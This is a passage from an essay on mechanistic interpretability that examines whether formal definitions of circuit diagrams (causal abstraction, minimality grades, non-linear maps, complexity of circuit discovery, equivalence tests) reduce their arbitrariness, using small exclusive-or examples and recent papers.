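| Compositional interpretability | The boxes, their explanations, the measure of error and the price of each part | Yes, within a tolerance for each box | Toy classifier with 64 inputs |
| Tensor diagrams | The layout and what the arrays represent | No | All of GPT-2 small |
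| RASP and TLang | The program and its features | Neither measures how well a program fits a trained model | Idealised induction and indirect object circuits |

Tensor diagrams can describe a whole language model exactly, because they leave out what its trained weights represent. Researchers have applied causal abstraction to a larger model, but only on narrow tasks, and many of the swaps failed. Its accuracy scores and the error rates for the axioms come from samples of inputs, so they don't bound the error over all inputs. A verified circuit matches its network on every input in its domain, but verification doesn't establish what any node represents.

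## Whether formal meaning makes diagrams less arbitrary

People who call circuit diagrams ad hoc may be making any of four complaints:

- The symbols are ambiguous, so two readers can take the same arrow to mean different things.
- Researchers chose the variables, the quantities that the boxes stand for, without a rule.
- Researchers tuned the thresholds after seeing the result.
- No experimental result could show that the diagram is wrong.

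A formal definition largely resolves the complaint about symbols. It can also make a diagram refutable, provided it limits how researchers match the boxes to the network. It does much less to reduce arbitrariness in the choice of variables and thresholds.

### Symbols and thresholds

The way researchers interpret a diagram's arrows can greatly change a test result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits for copying, in which a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. Each circuit is a list of edges between attention heads and MLP layers. Most researchers test such a circuit by keeping every edge that starts at a listed component, including edges that aren't in the circuit. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed edges. If a missing arrow is defined to mean a removed edge,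 only the stricter method tests that diagram.

A formal definition can include a tolerance, but someone still has to choose its value. Suppose the largest difference between a circuit's output and the network's anywhere in the domain is 0.8. The circuit fails if the tolerance is 0.5 and passes if it is 1, so a researcher who already knows the difference can choose a tolerance that gives a pass. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the 0.8 itself, but they need a verifier that can bound the difference.

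When a test relies on samples, researchers have to fix the threshold in advance or repeat the test on fresh data. If they try 20 settings and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 64% of the time, and no notation prevents this. Ameisen and colleagues picked their pruning thresholds by hand, and a formal language would have recorded those thresholds without justifying them.

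### Two correct circuits in one network

A small example from Hadad and colleagues shows why the choice of variables is harder to settle. It uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Any value that appears twice therefore cancels out. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

$$v_1=x_2,\qquad v_2=v_3=x_1,\qquad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\qquad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0$$

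The output is the exclusive-or of all six. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the network always outputs $x_2$.

The part $v_1$ is a correct circuit by itself. So is the pair $v_2$ and $v_4$, because

$$v_2\oplus v_4 = x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2) = x_2$$

One circuit suggests that the network passes $x_2$ along, while the other suggests that it mixes the two inputs and then removes $x_1$ from the mixture. Each circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation can't distinguish between the two explanations, because removing either circuit destroys the behaviour. Removing $v_1$ from the intact network leaves the output stuck at 0, and so does removing $v_2$ and $v_4$ together.

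Sixteen of the 64 possible sets of parts give the right output on every input. Researchers often narrow the choice by looking for a minimal circuit, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", all of which require the circuit to be correct.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
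| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | $v_2$ and $v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The set $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ is only locally minimal because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a correct circuit. Five circuits are subset-minimal: $v_1$ alone and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. Of these, only $v_1$ is cardinally minimal.

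Most search methods remove one part at a time as long as the circuit still works. In this network they would remove $v_6$ and then stop, because removing any one of the other five parts breaks the output. They would return a circuit of five parts even though one part is enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. The example lacks this property, since adding $v_2$ to $v_1$ changes the output. A circuit test that requires a verifier to certify both input-robustness and patching-robustness has this property under certain conditions.

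The same property sometimes lets researchers prove that a circuit is as small as possible. They look for groups of parts such that every correct circuit must include at least one part from each group. For instance, if every correct circuit needs A or B, and also needs C or D, then every correct circuit has at least two parts. In some of Hadad and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the ordinary search found a circuit whose size matched this kind of lower bound.

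But which circuit is smallest depends on how researchers divide the network. If they merged $v_2$ and $v_4$ into one supernode, the circuit made of those two would have one node, the same number as the circuit made of $v_1$. The smallest circuit also isn't necessarily the best description of the intact network, where flipping the value of any of the six parts flips the output.

### How many explanations fit

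In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit networks small enough for them to list every candidate. They tried finding a circuit first and then interpreting its parts, and also proposing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network.

In one small network trained to compute exclusive-or, 85 circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. When the researchers started from algorithms instead, they found 159 mappings from an algorithm to the network that passed the swap tests perfectly. More than one algorithm fit the network, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

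Larger networks had more explanations, and choosing only the sparsest circuits still left more than one. The problem also appeared in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

Stricter tests can narrow the choice. In one series of experiments, researchers listed all the circuits in an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, and found several that got all four inputs right. Adding noise to the inputs or making them much larger did not separate the two best circuits. Changing neurons that a circuit shares with the full network slightly favoured one of them. When the researchers pushed neurons outside the circuits to extreme values, neither circuit predicted the network's output well, which showed that both were incomplete but did not help to choose between them.

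Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers look for alternative circuits in other ways. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests whether separate parts of a group of neurons can each do the whole group's job. Makou and colleagues repeated the search for a circuit under slightly different conditions. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied how common the copied tokens were in the training text. They ran three searches per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which produced 75 circuits.

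The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and the ones for rare tokens were larger. These differences between the diagrams are not enough to show that the model copies rare tokens by a special mechanism. Edges found only for one frequency band also helped with the others, and a core of edges shared by most of the bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activity between rare and common tokens also left the behaviour intact.

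To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the tests detected the difference in all six. This makes their negative result for rare and common tokens fairly convincing, although the tests could easily have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

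Even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different circuits, probably because the network has several routes that can replace one another and tiny differences determine which ones the search removes. Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

Replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). Hadad and colleagues' guarantees cover a fixed circuit under small changes to its inputs, so they don't address this problem. *Certified Circuits* offers guarantees that the search will return a stable circuit when the set of examples changes. Stability is useful, but it doesn't make a circuit unique. A search could return $v_1$ every time even though $v_2$ with $v_4$ would also be correct.

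### Matching any network to any algorithm

Formal definitions seem to give researchers a better answer to the complaint that nothing could refute a diagram. Under causal abstraction, interventions on the diagram must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network, so a mismatch counts against the diagram. But researchers also choose the map between the two, and a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any diagram pass this test.

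Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for maps with no restrictions except that they must be reversible. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
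- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

A small example shows how the trick works. Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of *x* and *y*. Someone proposes that it first computes *V*, which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and then outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and *V* is 0. The map gives each pattern of activity a label with two parts, the value of *V* and the identity of the input. In normal use, only four of the eight possible labels occur:

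| Input (*x*, *y*) | Label in normal use | Output | Unused label | Output the algorithm requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | *V* = 0 | 0 | *V* = 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | *V* = 0 | 1 | *V* = 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | *V* = 0 | 1 | *V* = 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | *V* = 1 | 0 | *V* = 0 | 1 |

If researchers run the network on 1, 1 and swap in the value of *V* from 0, 0, they get an unused label, and the algorithm requires an output of 1. Whoever builds the map can attach this label to any spare pattern of activity that makes the network output 1. The same method works for the other unused labels and for a different choice of *V*. Every swap then succeeds, but only because the map contains the answers and the network performs the final step from activity to output.

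The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found in practice. They trained maps on Pythia language models, using the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Their algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. With a flexible non-linear map, swaps succeeded about 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights.

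In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, this kind of map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. A linear map did much worse at first and improved roughly as the model did.

These scores came from new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the map's training sentences. The map's accuracy was low on unfamiliar names, so a demanding test can expose at least some false matches.

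The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which can't look up an answer for each combination of inputs. This restriction assumes that the network stores each variable along its own set of directions. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons is a stronger assumption. If a network stored a variable along a curve, a linear map might miss it, and researchers would reject a correct diagram. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't include either assumption, so researchers have to justify whichever one they use with evidence about how networks represent variables.

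Some evidence supports the linear assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, so the assumption can't be relied on for every network. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can partly learn the task themselves.

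The choice of map can also change what researchers conclude about where a computation happens. In a three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects, researchers could use linear maps to find the results of the comparisons in the early layers, but these maps did much worse in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to think the variables are linear. Otherwise, they say, researchers have to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to do this yet.

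### Problems that are hard to solve exactly

Once we define exactly what a good circuit is, we can ask how hard it is to find one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, answer this for networks made only of MLP layers. In the table, "intractable" means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

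| Problem | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a correct circuit with at most *k* neurons | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| Count the correct circuits | Intractable | Intractable |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Unknown |

A circuit proposed for one input is quick to check by running it, but finding one is hard. Checking a circuit can also be hard when it has to work for all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit for all inputs belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than the class for one input. They think this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere.

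Finding a small circuit remains hard even when the network has few layers. Guaranteeing an approximate answer, such as a circuit close to the smallest size, can be as hard as guaranteeing an exact one.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because the search needs only one breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. The search starts with the whole network, which works, and an empty circuit, which doesn't. It tests a circuit halfway between them, which replaces the larger circuit if it works and the smaller one if it fails, and then repeats. After about 20 tests, a network of a million neurons is down to a working circuit and a failing one that differ by a single neuron, which is the breaking point. The working circuit may still contain many other neurons that it doesn't need.

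Adolfi and colleagues point out that ACDC, the search algorithm that removes edges one by one, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems in the table that they prove are intractable. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, however, which would explain why it often gives interesting results that are neither minimal nor faithful on all inputs.

Hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. They also don't show that small circuits are rare. Engineers routinely solve large instances of intractable problems with specialised programs, and researchers can translate the search for a small circuit on one input into a form that these programs accept. Hadad and colleagues used such a program to look for the smallest circuits in their image classifiers. A disproof of the exponential time hypothesis,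 like those that AI companies reported in October 2026, might allow faster searches, but it wouldn't by itself make them run in polynomial time.

A trained network might also have a structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far is against it. Some narrower questions are still manageable. For example, checking whether the output on one input stays the same whichever of 20 suspected backups are removed takes about a million runs, which is feasible for a small network.

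### Whether a diagram has to be unique

One reply to these results is that several explanations can be true at once. "$v_1$ alone is enough" and "$v_2$ and $v_4$ are enough" are both true of the exclusive-or network. They conflict only if someone presents each as the whole mechanism, and in that case both are false. For example, a complete diagram containing only $v_1$ would imply that changing $v_2$ has no effect, but changing $v_2$ flips the output. A formal definition helps because researchers who use one have to say which claim they are making.

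This reply doesn't cover cases such as the two incompatible mechanisms that research teams proposed for networks trained on group operations. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Any explanation that supports correct predictions and interventions may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control a network, but understanding how the network really works may require a stricter test.

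Somani, who verified the rebuilt circuit for quotation marks, also thinks an explanation need not be unique, as long as it provably accounts for the behaviour on a stated domain and still holds when someone intervenes. Software engineers can similarly prove that one part of a web browser never misuses memory without claiming that theirs is the only valid description of it.

The software comparison is persuasive for claims about what a mechanism does, but weaker for claims about what a model cannot do. To support the second kind of claim, a formal search has to rule out every other route through the whole model, which Somani's proof doesn't attempt.

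### Choosing the better explanation

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to list qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary.

Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose one explanation of a network's activity uses 10 active features from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses 8 from a dictionary of a million. The second uses fewer active features, but naming them takes more bits. Identifying one feature takes about 10 bits in the smaller dictionary and about 20 in the larger, so naming all the active features takes about 100 bits in the first explanation and 160 in the second. For sparse autoencoders, Ayonrinde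 and Jaburi favour description length over counting active features, partly because it discourages needless feature splitting. They also say that how best to measure simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score,

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation *E* gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. The explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. For example, adding an exception that improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to state lowers the score by 7. This gives the complaint about tuning a measurable form, because a diagram patched to fit each awkward result pays for every patch.

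By this standard, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think explanations based on sparse autoencoders may be ad hoc. Some features have little effect on the model's output, so researchers could change them without making the explanation noticeably worse. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear justification. Circuits do better on accuracy and can be refuted, but researchers usually explain each task separately, even when related tasks share components. An explanation that reused the same parts for many tasks would be harder to adjust, since changing it to fit one task could make it fit the others worse.

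### Testing whether two explanations are the same

Many circuits may be versions of one mechanism, so a test for this would be useful. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, complain that researchers often produce interpretations ad hoc. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares two models without requiring a description of either interpretation.

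For each model, the test creates variants by changing components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation the same. It then checks whether the model's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, each should win about half the time. Each of *n* rounds makes two such comparisons, one for each model. If *s* is the number of times a model's own variant is at least as close, the score is

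$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

When a model's own variant always wins, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. When it wins half the time, *s* equals *n* and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on cases where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, compiled them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. Models with the same program scored high. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects how similar two programs are, as well as whether they are identical.

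Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John", and Pythia models share another. The test produced the same grouping, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds for other tasks, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that passes the test. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

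The test still depends on some of the choices it might help justify. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by changing components that earlier researchers had left out of the circuit. If those researchers missed a backup head, changing it could make a variant behave differently from the original. Sun and Toneva also measured similarity by how well a linear function can convert one model's activity into the other's, so two models that store the same variable in different non-linear ways could wrongly appear to use different methods.
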